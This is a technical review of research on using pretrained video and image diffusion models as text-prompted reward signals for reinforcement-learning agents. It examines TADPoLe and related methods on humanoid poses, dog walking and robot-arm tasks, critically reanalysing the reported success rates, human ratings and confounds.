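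Better evidence comes from *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether video generators can distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones. The researchers rendered pairs of clips that looked alike except that one broke a physical law, for example by letting a ball bounce back too high. They added the same noise to both clips and counted an error whenever a generator denoised the impossible clip at least as accurately as the possible one. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent.

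| Generator | Average error rate | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 60.8% | 51.7% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion parameters | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Hunyuan | 43.6% | 21.7% |

AnimateDiff was the worst of the 12 models, and on average it favoured the impossible clips. The best models did slightly better than chance overall and far better than chance on the pendulum, whose repeated swing is somewhat like a gait. Yuan and colleagues also had people rate the physical realism of each model's videos, and models with more realistic videos tended to be better judges (a rank correlation of 0.44). This is more encouraging than the results for image generators, where newer versions of Stable Diffusion were often no better at judging than older ones.

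These error rates probably understate how useful the models could be in a TADPoLe reward. Yuan and colleagues compared the plain denoising error of two clips, and they suspect that some impossible clips get the lower error because they are simpler to model. TADPoLe's naturalness term subtracts the error measured without the prompt, which should remove some of this bias. But their scenes contain balls, cloth, water and shadows, not walking bodies, so a good score doesn't show that a model can recognise a limp.

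They also found that most models judged better with more frames, whereas Luo and colleagues' agents did worse with eight. Both results can be true because a longer clip gives a judge more evidence about whether a movement is plausible, but can make it harder for an agent to work out which of its actions earned the reward.

Video-TADPoLe would need changes to use one of these newer models. AnimateDiff compresses each frame separately, so it returns a separate noise prediction for every frame. CogVideoX compresses a video in time as well as in space, so one entry of its compressed video can represent several frames, and the program would need a new rule for dividing the score among the actions. The best noise level would probably change too, since Yuan and colleagues found that the levels that most clearly separated possible from impossible clips varied between models and scenes. The larger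 Wan model has about nine times as many parameters as AnimateDiff, which would add considerable computation because the reward has to be calculated throughout millions of steps.

By late 2026, researchers were mostly using newer video generators for purposes other than providing rewards. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), the generator replaces the simulator and produces video of what the robot does, while GPT-4o, a vision-language model, evaluates whether the task succeeded. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses the same setup, with Qwen3-VL as the evaluator. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) does get a reward from the video generator Cosmos-Predict 2, but through an added network trained on ground-truth rewards.

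Newer generators have also guided movement without training an agent. *MotionPhysics* (2026) uses video diffusion models to adjust a physical simulation until it fits a description such as "An elastic bird is hitting the ground", much as DreamFusion adjusted 3D objects. It replaces DreamFusion's loss with one designed for motion, and produces consistent elastic movement in birds that differ in texture and shape. A reward for walking might benefit from a similar change, since TADPoLe's formulas don't separate how a body moves from how it looks.

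Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a walking result with a newer generator in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They used CogVideoX to generate a video of the desired behaviour and rewarded the agent partly for resembling it. On a task where a two-legged figure has to walk, the return rose from 640 with the environment's reward alone to 782 with the video reward added, without fine-tuning the generator. But the agent received the environment's reward throughout, so the experiment can't show that the generator could teach walking by itself.

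*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods but excludes video generators unless they include a part that judges whether the task is fulfilled, because a generator's predictions describe what is probable or feasible, not what has been achieved. This objection applies fully to rewards based on likelihood alone, but less to a reward that compares predictions with and without the prompt, since that comparison depends on the task description. Even so, a clip of a dog stepping on the spot can fit the words "a dog walking" very well.

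## Do agents learn the pose or task that the prompt names?

Luo and colleagues train a humanoid or a dog to hold a pose using only the generator's score as the reward. When they train a robot arm, they add the benchmark's sparse success signal. Only the pose experiments therefore show what a prompt and a frozen generator can achieve by themselves. The robot-arm experiments show whether the generator's score helps an agent that also receives a signal when it succeeds.

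### Standing up

Luo and colleagues give a ground-truth return for only one pose, standing. They describe the benchmark's reward for standing as depending on how straight the humanoid's spine is. They trained every agent with TD-MPC under the same settings, so the rows below differ only in the source of the reward. The maximum return is 300, and standard deviations, where given, are over five seeds.

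| Source of the reward | Standing return |
|---|---|
| Text2Reward, code written by GPT-3.5 | 10.50 |
| LIV, a contrastive model adapted to robot videos | 11.27 |
| VLM-RM, which compares frame and prompt with CLIP | 247.05 (± 16.90) |
| TADPoLe | 254.43 (± 8.76) |
| Ground-truth reward | 287.68 (± 4.64) |

TADPoLe's humanoid earned 88 per cent of the return that the ground-truth reward produced, and VLM-RM's earned 86 per cent. The 7-point difference in return means little, because results varied so much between seeds that two equally good methods would often differ by that much over five runs each. Neither method had the advantage of a bigger model, since VLM-RM's version of CLIP and TADPoLe's Stable Diffusion 2.1 both have about 1.3 billion parameters.

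Standing is also a weak test of whether the agent follows the prompt. Most people in captioned photographs are probably upright, so a reward that depended only on the words "a person" might also produce a standing humanoid. Luo and colleagues also chose the weights of the two reward terms partly using this same return. A lotus position or the splits is a better test, because an agent is unlikely to reach either without some guidance from the prompt, and nobody tuned the reward for them.

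### Four poses judged by people

In the published code, brown-palm's example commands for the splits and for standing differ only in the prompt. The environment, starting pose and noise level are the same, so any difference between the resulting agents must come from the prompt or from chance.

The benchmark has no reward for kneeling, the splits or the lotus position, so Luo and colleagues asked their 25 paid participants whether a video of each trained agent matched its prompt. Standing was the only pose they tested on the dog, and they used the participants' answers there too. Using only those answers for the dog is slightly odd, because the example command for this pose uses a benchmark task named "dog-stand", which suggests that a hand-written reward existed. Reporting the dog's return under that reward would have been a useful check on the participants' judgement.

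The table gives the number of people, out of 25, who accepted each video.

| Prompt | TADPoLe | VLM-RM | LIV | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 15 (60%) | 13 (52%) | 7 (28%) | 1 (4%) |
| "a person doing splits" | 21 (84%) | 16 (64%) | 22 (88%) | 0 |
| "a person kneeling" | 16 (64%) | 12 (48%) | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| "a dog standing" | 21 (84%) | 4 (16%) | 0 | 10 (40%) |

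TADPoLe is the only method that a majority of participants accepted for every prompt. They unanimously rejected three of the videos, so they weren't simply being generous.

Some of the comparisons are very close, though. In their main results, Luo and colleagues replace each percentage with a tick for a majority or a cross for anything less. VLM-RM gets a tick for the lotus position with 13 votes and a cross for kneeling with 12, so one changed vote would have reversed either result.

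For kneeling, four more people accepted TADPoLe's video than VLM-RM's. Everyone judged both videos, so only those who accepted one and rejected the other affect the comparison. In the case most favourable to TADPoLe, there were only four such people and all of them accepted its video. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so even then the lead could easily be luck. The two-person lead on the lotus position is even weaker evidence.

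LIV beat TADPoLe on the splits, by 22 people to 21, but it did poorly on the other three poses, so this result doesn't make it the better reward for poses. Its low standing return indicates that its humanoid stayed on the ground, and LIV may have won only because a body on the ground with its legs apart is already close to the splits.

TADPoLe's only clear win is the standing dog. It led the code from GPT-3.5 by 11 people and VLM-RM by 17, which is too much to attribute to chance regardless of how the individual answers overlapped. It also succeeded with a body that looks less like the usual subject of a photograph than a humanoid does and takes more action values to control.

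The 64 per cent for kneeling is hard to judge because the participants saw no correct example. A video of a humanoid posed by hand would have shown how many people accept a plain simulated body as kneeling at all. The lotus position requires each foot to rest on the opposite thigh, and the simulated joints may not bend that far.

Participants judged only one agent per method, so the 64 per cent for kneeling also isn't the chance that a new training run will produce a kneeling humanoid. For standing, the small standard deviation shows that all five runs went well. Luo and colleagues give no standard deviation for the other poses, so readers can't tell from the paper how likely a new run is to work for them.

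### From all fours to one knee

Luo and colleagues also show some agents after 500,000, 1 million, 1.5 million and 2 million steps. With the prompt "a person kneeling", the humanoid first learned to kneel on all fours, and later on one knee. With "a person standing with hands on hips", the early agents failed altogether. By 1.5 million steps the humanoid could stand, and by 2 million its hands were on its hips.

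In the second case, the agent got the overall posture right before the details. A reward based on noisy frames would probably produce this order, since the outline of a standing body survives the noise better than the position of a hand. The length of training therefore matters, because someone who had stopped the second run at 1.5 million steps would have concluded that half the prompt had no effect on the reward.

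The hands-on-hips agent was part of a small test of whether changes in wording matter. Luo and colleagues trained separate humanoids with the prompts "a person standing", "a person standing with hands above head" and "a person standing with hands on hips". They report that the arms matched the prompt each time, and take this as evidence that TADPoLe is sensitive to fine details of the wording. On their project page, they write more cautiously that the humanoid "seeks to place their hands on their hips".

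This is evidence against the earlier worry that the alignment term might mostly measure whether the frame shows a person. If it did, nothing would push the arms into different positions for the three prompts. A humanoid is also unlikely to put both hands on its hips by accident. Similarly, the prompts for three of the four rated poses all include the words "a person", yet they led to visibly different poses.

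Still, Luo and colleagues judged the arms by eye, and they don't report ratings or the number of runs behind each picture. They could easily have shown participants the three videos in random order and asked them to match each one to its prompt. Someone guessing would get all three right one time in six. The same test with VLM-RM would have shown whether a contrastive model also responds to such details.

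Success with one phrase also doesn't guarantee success with the next. Luo and colleagues list as a limitation that users can't control how much each word of the prompt contributes to the reward. If an agent stands correctly but doesn't place its hands as the prompt describes, the user can only reword the prompt or train again.

### A robot arm that also learns when it has succeeded

For each of the 12 Meta-World tasks, Luo and colleagues trained ten agents with different seeds and tested each agent in 30 attempts. No agent inserted a peg into its slot or placed an object on a shelf, so the main results exclude those two tasks. TADPoLe and VLM-RM were both used alongside the success signal in training. On the other ten tasks, agents trained with TADPoLe succeeded in 50.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 25.0 per cent for those trained with VLM-RM.

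Because the success signal can be enough to learn a task by itself, we can't conclude from these two numbers that the generator taught the arm to do about half of the tasks. Luo and colleagues also tested the success signal alone and report the results in the appendix. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | Success signal alone | Signal and TADPoLe | Signal and VLM-RM |
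|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Closing a door | 99.7 | 100 | 79.7 |
| Opening a drawer | 74.7 | 45.3 | 10.0 |
| Closing a drawer | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Opening a window | 94.3 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Closing a window | 93.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Pushing a mug | 46.3 | 18.6 | 4.0 |
| Pressing a button | 86.7 | 73.0 | 30.0 |
| Pushing a ball into a net | 12.7 | 25.0 | 5.3 |
| Pulling a lever | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |
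| Average of these ten | 60.7 | 50.6 | 25.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 50.6 | 42.2 | 20.8 |

On average, the agents did worse with the generator's score than without it. Adding TADPoLe's score lowered the average by 10 percentage points on the same ten tasks. The figure of 50.6 appears both for TADPoLe and for the success signal alone, but the two are not directly comparable because the first covers ten tasks and the second covers twelve.

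TADPoLe's lead over VLM-RM therefore shows only that CLIP's score harmed performance more than the generator's did. On this evidence, an engineer who has a reliable success signal for these tasks would usually do better without the generator.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the success signal does better overall. They conclude that TADPoLe is preferable to VLM-RM as a source of step-by-step reward, and the table supports this. They also conclude that TADPoLe can solve more tasks than the alternatives, which is true if a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds. TADPoLe then solves nine tasks, while VLM-RM and the success signal alone solve eight each. If at least half of the attempts must succeed, TADPoLe solves four and the success signal alone solves six.

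### How a helpful score could do harm

The damage is clearest in the window-closing task. With the success signal alone, the success rate was 93.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 16.9 points over ten seeds, so each of the ten agents must have succeeded in at least about 40 per cent of its attempts. When the same algorithm also received TADPoLe's score, the success rate fell to 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 45.8 points, which fits three agents that always closed the window and seven that never did.

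Luo and colleagues don't investigate the cause, but the way the two rewards combine suggests one. Suppose the generator gives a reward of 0.6 per step when the arm rests against the window frame and 0.3 in most other places. An agent that has never closed the window earns more by staying at the frame than by moving to most other places. An agent with only the success signal gets no reward until it closes the window by chance, so it has no reason to prefer any place and keeps trying different movements. TD-MPC also lowers the minimum randomness in its actions from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 25,000 steps, which makes an early preference harder to undo.

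If this explanation is right, the harm happens before an agent's first success, because once it has closed the window, the success signal of 2 outweighs the 0.3 it could gain by going back to the frame. Random noise in the generator's score is a less likely cause, because VLM-RM adds no noise and did worse.

If this is right, a different mixture might do better, such as one with a larger success signal or a generator's score that shrinks during training. Luo and colleagues reused the reward weights from the humanoid, so the comparison shows only that one particular mixture did harm on average. A generator's score might still help an agent that has a success signal.

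### Opening a door

On the robot arm, the door task gives the best evidence that the generator helps. No agent ever opened the door when trained with the success signal alone or with VLM-RM's score, but four of the ten agents trained with TADPoLe's score apparently learned to. An agent can't learn from the success signal until it first succeeds, so the generator's score must have made that first success more likely, perhaps by leading those four agents to the door handle. VLM-RM's failure suggests that having just any score at every step isn't enough.

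Luck alone is an unlikely but possible explanation. If the score made no difference and four of the 20 runs, counting those with and without it, succeeded anyway, all four would fall in the TADPoLe group about 4 per cent of the time. One such result among ten tasks is also less surprising than it would be if only one task had been tested.

Pushing a ball into a net also improved, from 12.7 to 25.0 per cent. Individual agents varied by about 15 points in both groups, so a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The losses on closing the window and pushing the mug are much harder to explain by chance.

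Two experiments would show how much the words contributed. One would train the arm with the generator's score and no success signal. Luo and colleagues report results for the success signal alone and for the two together, but not for the score alone, so none of their robot-arm results come from language alone. The other would train an agent on the door-opening task with a wrong prompt, such as "closing a door". If it still succeeded in four runs out of ten, the score would be helping by drawing the arm to the door, regardless of what the prompt asked it to do there.

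### Runs that always succeed or never do

Many of the agents behind the 50.6 per cent average either always succeed or never do, so the average does not mean that a typical agent succeeds about half the time. VLM-RM's 10 per cent for opening a drawer could likewise come from one agent that always succeeded and nine that never did.

Noise in TADPoLe's reward can't fully explain the split, because VLM-RM's runs split the same way and its reward has no such noise. The success signal also helps produce the pattern. An agent that happens to open the door early gets a reliable reward and soon repeats the action, while one that doesn't has only the generator's score to learn from and may settle on another behavior. Standing has no such success threshold. A humanoid's score can rise a little with each improvement in posture, and all five agents ended up with similar results.

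When success can be checked automatically, the variation between runs mainly means more training. If each run has a 40 per cent chance of producing an agent that opens the door, five runs have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one, but they take 3.5 million steps instead of 700,000. The benchmark can then pick out the successful agent, whereas somebody has to watch the videos to find an agent that kneels.

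### Tests by other groups

Wang and colleagues compared TADPoLe with their own method, GenReward, which rewards an agent for resembling a generated video. They chose five medium or hard Meta-World tasks, four of which TADPoLe's developers had not tried. The robot arm had to pick up and place an object, lift one out of a hole, move a puck from one bin to another, put an object on a shelf, and take an assembly apart.

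TADPoLe did worse than all the other baselines, including an agent trained with only the benchmark's hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues report rather low average returns for that agent on three of the tasks (193, 398 and 154), but they show TADPoLe's results only as curves. On the task with the two bins, TADPoLe's arm never touched the puck.

The test differs from the original experiments in several ways. Wang and colleagues trained their agents with DreamerV3 instead of TD-MPC, and their policies worked from camera images instead of the state of the simulation. They limited episodes to 256 steps and measured return instead of success. They don't specify the noise level or weights they used for TADPoLe, and the original walking experiments showed that these settings can matter a lot. A reward scaled for TD-MPC may not have suited DreamerV3.

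It is also unclear whether TADPoLe's score replaced the hand-written reward in this test or was added to it. If it replaced the reward, the loss is unsurprising, because the test compared a prompt with a carefully engineered formula. If it was added, this is another case where the generator's score made the agent worse.

The choice of tasks probably also matters. In the original experiments, TADPoLe had already failed to place an object on a shelf, as had every other method Luo and colleagues tried. All five tasks require gripping an object, often a small one. A puck covers only a small part of the frame, and the usual noise levels may leave little of it for the generator to respond to. The improvement in pushing a ball into a net is a counterexample, though that task doesn't require a grip.

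A second paper, *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), reprints the TADPoLe success rates that Luo and colleagues published for six tasks, so its TADPoLe results are not independent. It compares them with results from its own method, RL-SaLLM-F, in which a language model compares written records of the agent's attempts and a reward model learns from its choices. RL-SaLLM-F averages 75.0 per cent across the six tasks, against 55.4 for TADPoLe.

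The comparison has two flaws. The paper describes all these methods as working without feedback from the environment, although TADPoLe's agents had the success signal. It also seems to have mixed up two tasks. Its scores for pulling a handle, 0 for TADPoLe and 11.3 for VLM-RM, are identical to those Luo and colleagues reported for pulling a lever, a different Meta-World task. Without the handle task, the averages are 78.6 and 66.5 per cent, and the gap falls from 20 points to 12. The success signal alone averaged 71.0 on the remaining five tasks.

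Luo and colleagues used the video version of the reward again in their 2025 follow-up. No other group appears to have published a rerun of the pose experiments, which are the ones that rely on language alone. The code is public, and the commands for standing and the splits take only a few lines.

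## Does the generator need to have seen the agent's world?

Frames of a Meta-World robot arm look quite unlike the pictures that Stable Diffusion and AnimateDiff were trained on. An obvious remedy for a poor score is to show the generator the agent's environment first. Researchers have tried this with anything from 20 still pictures to hundreds of expert videos, and more data hasn't always given better results.

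### Scorers trained only on experts

The earliest of these methods needed the most data. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced VIPER, which trains a video model from scratch on expert recordings and then freezes it. The model compresses each frame into a small grid of codes and learns to predict the next frame's codes from the preceding frames. The reward is

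log p(next frame | recent frames) + β × exploration bonus

The bonus rewards unfamiliar situations, which is necessary because the most probable video is often dull. Escontrela and colleagues compare it to a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The single most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, although nobody would ever see it. Without the bonus, the agents' behaviour collapsed. Robot arms caused a related problem. The arm barely moves between neighbouring frames, so the model gave a high likelihood to not moving at all. The researchers solved this by using only every fourth frame.

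VIPER worked well on the 28 tasks it was tested on. On 15 Control Suite tasks it came close to an agent trained on the ground-truth reward, and on six robot-arm tasks it did better than an agent that had only a sparse success signal. But the Control Suite videos came from agents that had already learned the tasks from the ground-truth reward, so VIPER indirectly depended on someone having written that reward.

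A scorer trained only on successful examples can also go wrong as soon as something unfamiliar appears. In the expert videos of Pong, the opponent's score was always zero. Once the opponent scored a point, the agent's play became erratic. Escontrela and colleagues got better results by hiding the scoreboard from the model.

*Diffusion Reward* takes a different number from a similar model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, noticed that a video diffusion model trained on experts produces much the same next frame every time if the preceding frames look expert, and more varied ones if they don't. On one measure of visual difference, its predictions varied about 3.5 times as much after random behaviour as after expert behaviour. Their method rewards low variety, or more exactly low entropy, in three steps:

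1. Give the model the agent's last two frames.
2. Have it generate a next frame from random noise, in ten denoising steps.
3. Estimate how probable that generated frame is according to the model itself, and use this as the score.

The entropy score does not depend on the agent's real next frame. That frame affects the score only one step later, when it is one of the two frames the model starts from. The full reward also includes a novelty bonus, weighted 0.95 against 0.05 for the entropy score, and a sparse success signal.

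Huang and colleagues report improvements over the best competing method of 38 per cent on seven Meta-World tasks, with 20 expert videos per task, and 35 per cent on three robot-hand tasks, with 50 videos per task. All the competing methods, including VIPER, also had the success signal. In a side experiment, their agents did worse when they removed the randomness from the generation step, so that the same frames always earned the same reward. They think the randomness helps agents explore. This bears on TADPoLe, whose random noise seemed a nuisance earlier.

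Neither method can take a prompt such as "a person kneeling". VIPER's model for several tasks receives a label, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the task's place in the training set, so a new sentence has no corresponding label. Diffusion Reward's model receives no label at all, because Huang and colleagues pooled the videos of all tasks. Both methods can still help slightly beyond their training videos. VIPER taught one robot arm a saucepan task without any video of that arm doing it, and Diffusion Reward helped on five Meta-World tasks that were not in its videos. The success signal presumably conveyed what was new about those five tasks, since the generator had no information about which task the agent was supposed to do.

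More recent work has added language but still needs expert demonstrations. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on successful demonstrations with written goals. The model uses the recent frames and the goal to predict how the scene should change over the next few steps, as a direction and a distance in a space of image features. The reward compares this prediction with the actual change. A movement in the right direction but only half as far scores 0.35, one in the opposite direction scores −1, and an arm that stays put scores about −0.3. VIPER could give a motionless arm a high score, but this formula can't as long as the model predicts some movement. Zhang and colleagues report less reward hacking (agents scoring well without doing the task) than with rewards that estimate progress.

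### Four ways to adapt an internet generator

TADPoLe, by contrast, accepts any sentence, but its generator was not trained on data from the agent's environment. *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, the 2025 follow-up by Luo and colleagues, tries to combine that flexibility with knowledge of the environment. It starts from AnimateDiff and compares four ways of adding in-domain data.

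**Direct finetuning** trains AnimateDiff further on captioned videos from the environment, updating only the motion module and not the image part. Training on a few videos may overwrite some of what the module learned from millions.

**Subject customisation** instead trains only the image part, on the 20 captioned still pictures mentioned earlier, so the generator's knowledge of movement still comes entirely from the internet.

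**Probabilistic adaptation** leaves AnimateDiff frozen. Luo and colleagues train a separate model on the in-domain videos, with about 109 million parameters against AnimateDiff's 1.5 billion, and combine the two models' noise predictions. Let c and u be AnimateDiff's predictions with and without the prompt, and c′ and u′ those of the small model. The combined prediction is

u′ + α(c′ + γc − u′)

**Inverse probabilistic adaptation**, which the paper introduces, exchanges their roles:

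u + α(c + γc′ − u)

Without the γ term, each formula is ordinary classifier-free guidance, where α is the earlier 1 + ω. The γ term mixes in the other model. Adding noise predictions corresponds roughly to multiplying probabilities, so the mixture favours videos probable under both models.

The difference between the versions is easier to see with numbers. When they used these mixtures to generate video, Luo and colleagues set α to 2.5, with γ at 0.1 for the ordinary version and 0.5 for the inverse. This gives

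ordinary: 2.5c′ + 0.25c − 1.5u′

inverse: 2.5c + 1.25c′ − 1.5u

The large model contributes a tenth as much as the small one in the ordinary version and twice as much in the inverse version.

### Results on nine robot-arm tasks

Luo and colleagues then trained agents with the Video-TADPoLe reward, using each generator in turn. For the robot arm, the in-domain data came from seven Meta-World tasks, only two of which were among the nine test tasks. For walking, it came from 20 demonstrations. The success rates average three seeds per task, and the walking returns average five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

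| Generator | In-domain data | Robot arm | Humanoid walking | Dog walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified AnimateDiff | none | 39.8% | 145.8 (± 48.2) | 60.2 (± 8.8) |
| Small model alone | expert videos | 30.2% | 2.4 (± 0.3) | 76.2 (± 29.5) |
| Direct finetuning | expert videos | 31.0% | 111.5 (± 106.4) | 44.6 (± 44.3) |
| Subject customisation | 20 still pictures | 44.0% | 174.7 (± 42.7) | 117.9 (± 49.7) |
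| Probabilistic adaptation | expert videos | 40.2% | 1.8 (± 0.2) | 11.3 (± 0.9) |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | expert videos | 68.3% | 92.6 (± 51.1) | 88.7 (± 9.0) |

Nine tasks with three seeds each make 27 agents, so one agent that always succeeds instead of always failing raises the average by 3.7 points. The still pictures beat the unmodified generator by 4.2 points, equivalent to about one such agent, while inverse adaptation beat it by 28.5 points, equivalent to nearly eight. Inverse adaptation also raised the average from 37.5 to 65.2 per cent when Luo and colleagues replaced AnimateDiff with AnimateLCM.

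The mixture did better than either model alone. Agents trained with it opened the window in 98.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.1 per cent for AnimateDiff and 33.3 per cent for the small model. They opened the door in 65.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 0 per cent for AnimateDiff and 31.1 per cent for the small model. With AnimateLCM in the mixture, they opened the door in every attempt.

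Training the generator on videos of the task itself was not enough. The small model's training data included 25 expert videos of the arm pushing a coffee mug, yet agents trained with its rewards never pushed the mug into place. Agents trained with rewards from the unmodified AnimateDiff, which had been trained on none of that data, succeeded in 28.9 per cent of attempts.

Language probably explains part of the gap between the two mixtures. The small model was trained on captions that were just the names of the seven tasks, such as "dial turn" and "door close". None contains the word "open", but three of the nine test tasks involve opening something. Luo and colleagues suggest that the ordinary mixture relies too heavily on the small model's response to the prompt, which may be inaccurate for new tasks, while the inverse mixture relies mainly on AnimateDiff to interpret the words.

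### Was there a success signal?

The paper doesn't mention the sparse success signal that Luo and colleagues used in their original Meta-World experiments, so it's unclear how impressive 68.3 per cent is. The signal may have been used here too, because the paper describes its set-up as following that of Video-TADPoLe, with the same learning algorithm and number of training steps.

In the original experiments, agents with the success signal and no generator averaged 67.4 per cent on these same nine tasks. If the 2025 agents also had the signal, the best adapted generator only matched the result without a generator, and all the others made the agents worse. If they didn't have it, a prompt, a frozen generator and videos of mostly different tasks were enough to match the success rate of agents trained with the signal. That would be the strongest result for this kind of reward on a robot arm.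 It would also make the 39.8 per cent for the unmodified AnimateDiff much more impressive, since those agents would have learned from words and pictures alone.

The success rates don't show whether the 2025 agents received the success signal. Many of them failed completely on tasks that this signal alone usually teaches, such as closing a window, which might suggest that they didn't receive it. But agents trained with CLIP's score in the original experiments did receive it, and they never closed the window either. Until someone checks, 68.3 per cent is good evidence that inverse adaptation beats the other generators, which were presumably all tested in the same way, but weak evidence about what such a reward can do without the success signal.

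### Still pictures and walking

The walking results don't have this problem, because the humanoid and the dog receive no success signal. Adapting AnimateDiff with 20 still pictures, the least demanding method, gave both their highest returns. Luo and colleagues call this striking, since the pictures contain no movement. It suggests that AnimateDiff had already learned something about how dogs walk but was poor at recognising this particular dog.

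The humanoid's improvement could easily be luck, because it is smaller than the variation between runs. The dog's improvement is harder to attribute to luck, but its standard deviation rose from 8.8 to 49.7, so some of the five runs probably gained little. Inverse adaptation gave the dog a smaller but much more consistent improvement, to 88.7 with a standard deviation of 9.0.

The baseline is also not quite comparable. The figures for the unmodified AnimateDiff are almost identical to those in the TADPoLe paper, so Luo and colleagues probably carried them over. TADPoLe used the prompts "a person walking" and "a dog walking" and the best of four context windows. The 2025 experiments always used an eight-frame window, and their prompts included "an action figure walking" and "a pharaoh hound walking". "An action figure" describes the simulated humanoid fairly well, so some of the improvement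 may come from better wording. Running the unmodified generator with the new prompts and settings would show how much of the improvement comes from those changes.

Most of the methods that used videos made the humanoid perform worse. The small model was trained only on walking, yet the humanoid trained with it earned a return of just 2.4. Luo and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to capture how these bodies move, and its weakness carried over into the mixtures, especially the one it dominated. Direct finetuning gave erratic results, with a mean of 111.5 and a standard deviation of 106.4, which would fit three humanoids that walked better than the baseline and two that hardly moved.

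Luo and colleagues nevertheless found direct finetuning the best choice for prompts that describe new behaviour. Their example is "a dog jumping". The finetuned generator first produced a plausible video from this prompt, then served "simply as a critic", according to their project page, while a dog learned to jump. The evidence is a set of frames from one trained dog. They don't give a number for the unmodified generator on the same prompt, so it is hard to say how much the videos of walking contributed.

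### A poor artist can be a good judge

The generator that produced the most realistic videos of the robot arm was one of the worst sources of reward for it. Luo and colleagues had each generator produce videos of Meta-World tasks from pure noise, then compared them with real recordings using the Fréchet Video Distance. This measures how far apart two collections of videos are in a space of learned features, so a lower distance means a closer match. They repeated the comparison with videos that the generators restored from recordings heavily corrupted with noise (level 700). The distances below are for tasks absent from the in-domain data.

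| Generator | Drawn from pure noise | Restored from corrupted frames | Success as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified AnimateDiff | 4,470 | 2,643 | 39.8% |
| Small model alone | 3,081 | 610 | 30.2% |
| Direct finetuning | 915 | 979 | 31.0% |
| Subject customisation | 2,316 | 1,712 | 44.0% |
| Probabilistic adaptation | 1,238 | 631 | 40.2% |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 1,250 | 682 | 68.3% |

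A generator has to supply less to compute a reward than to draw a video. Drawing requires it to generate the table, the camera angle and the arm from scratch, over many denoising steps in which early mistakes affect everything that follows. When it computes a reward, it starts from the agent's own frames, which still contain some of the scene even under heavy noise, and it makes its predictions only once. This helps the small model, whose distance from real recordings falls from 3,081 to 610 when it has corrupted frames to work from.

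The TADPoLe formula makes the task easier still, because the generator only has to get the effect of the words right. If it always gets the texture of the table wrong in the same way, the error appears in both predictions and cancels out of the alignment term.

The table gives little support to Luo and colleagues' proposal that restoring corrupted frames well is a sign of a useful reward. The inverse mixture does well on both, as they point out, but the small model restores frames best of all and has the lowest success rate. The two mixtures are nearly equal at restoring frames, yet one leads the other by 28 points as a reward. Familiarity with the environment helps only if the generator still responds to the prompt. A model may restore an arm scene accurately while making almost no use of the prompt. Its two predictions are then both good but nearly identical, so the reward is close to zero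 for every frame, whatever the arm does.

### How far each method is from "without demonstrations"

The methods differ in what somebody has to record before the agent can start.

| Method | What the generator needs from the environment | Accepts a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified AnimateDiff | nothing | yes |
| Subject customisation | still pictures of the agent | yes |
| Direct finetuning and both mixtures | expert videos, which may show other tasks | yes |
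| Diffusion Reward | expert videos, usually of the task | no |
| VIPER | expert videos, usually of the task | no |

Even the approach in the second row used some demonstrations when Luo and colleagues carried it out. They chose the noise levels for the adapted generators by policy discrimination, which needs an expert video from each environment. For the robot arm, they also seem to have taken the still pictures from the data set that contained the expert videos. Pictures of an arm moving at random might work as well, since they only need to show what the arm looks like, but they didn't test that.

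### Do the recordings have to show skill?

Anyone can make clumsy recordings by running an untrained agent, so the need for expert videos would matter much less if clumsy ones worked too. Luo and colleagues tested this with videos from an agent that took an expert action only 30 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. Inverse adaptation kept its overall success rate with these recordings, while the ordinary mixture got worse. On closing a drawer, the inverse mixture improved from 53.3 to 93.3 per cent. Luo and colleagues take these results as a promising sign that adapting a generator may not require expert demonstrations.

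However, the experiment tested planning, not reward, so no agent learned from a score. In visual planning, the generator draws the next eight frames of a successful attempt. A separate network, called an inverse dynamics model, works out which action leads from one frame to the next. The arm carries out the first action, and then the generator draws a new plan. The two uses can give quite different results. With expert data, the two mixtures were about equally good at planning, but the inverse mixture was far better as a reward. Luo and colleagues say such differences are hard to explain.

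The planner also had some expert help, because its inverse dynamics model learned from both expert and clumsy recordings. Luo and colleagues used the same inverse dynamics model for every adaptation method. So the test shows that the video generator can tolerate poor examples, but not that the whole system can work without good ones. Poor examples might do even less harm when the generator supplies a reward, since the small model would still learn what the scene looks like, but nobody seems to have tested this.

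The same group continued with planning in *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents SILVR. In SILVR, a video model plans attempts at a new task and then trains on the attempts that worked. On 12 new Meta-World tasks, four rounds of this raised the success rate from 14.7 to 44.2 per cent. SILVR still needs a way to identify the successful attempts. In most experiments the benchmark's own check or a human did this, but the planner also improved when the vision-language models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it. The loop also worked when the initial recordings showed mostly random actions.

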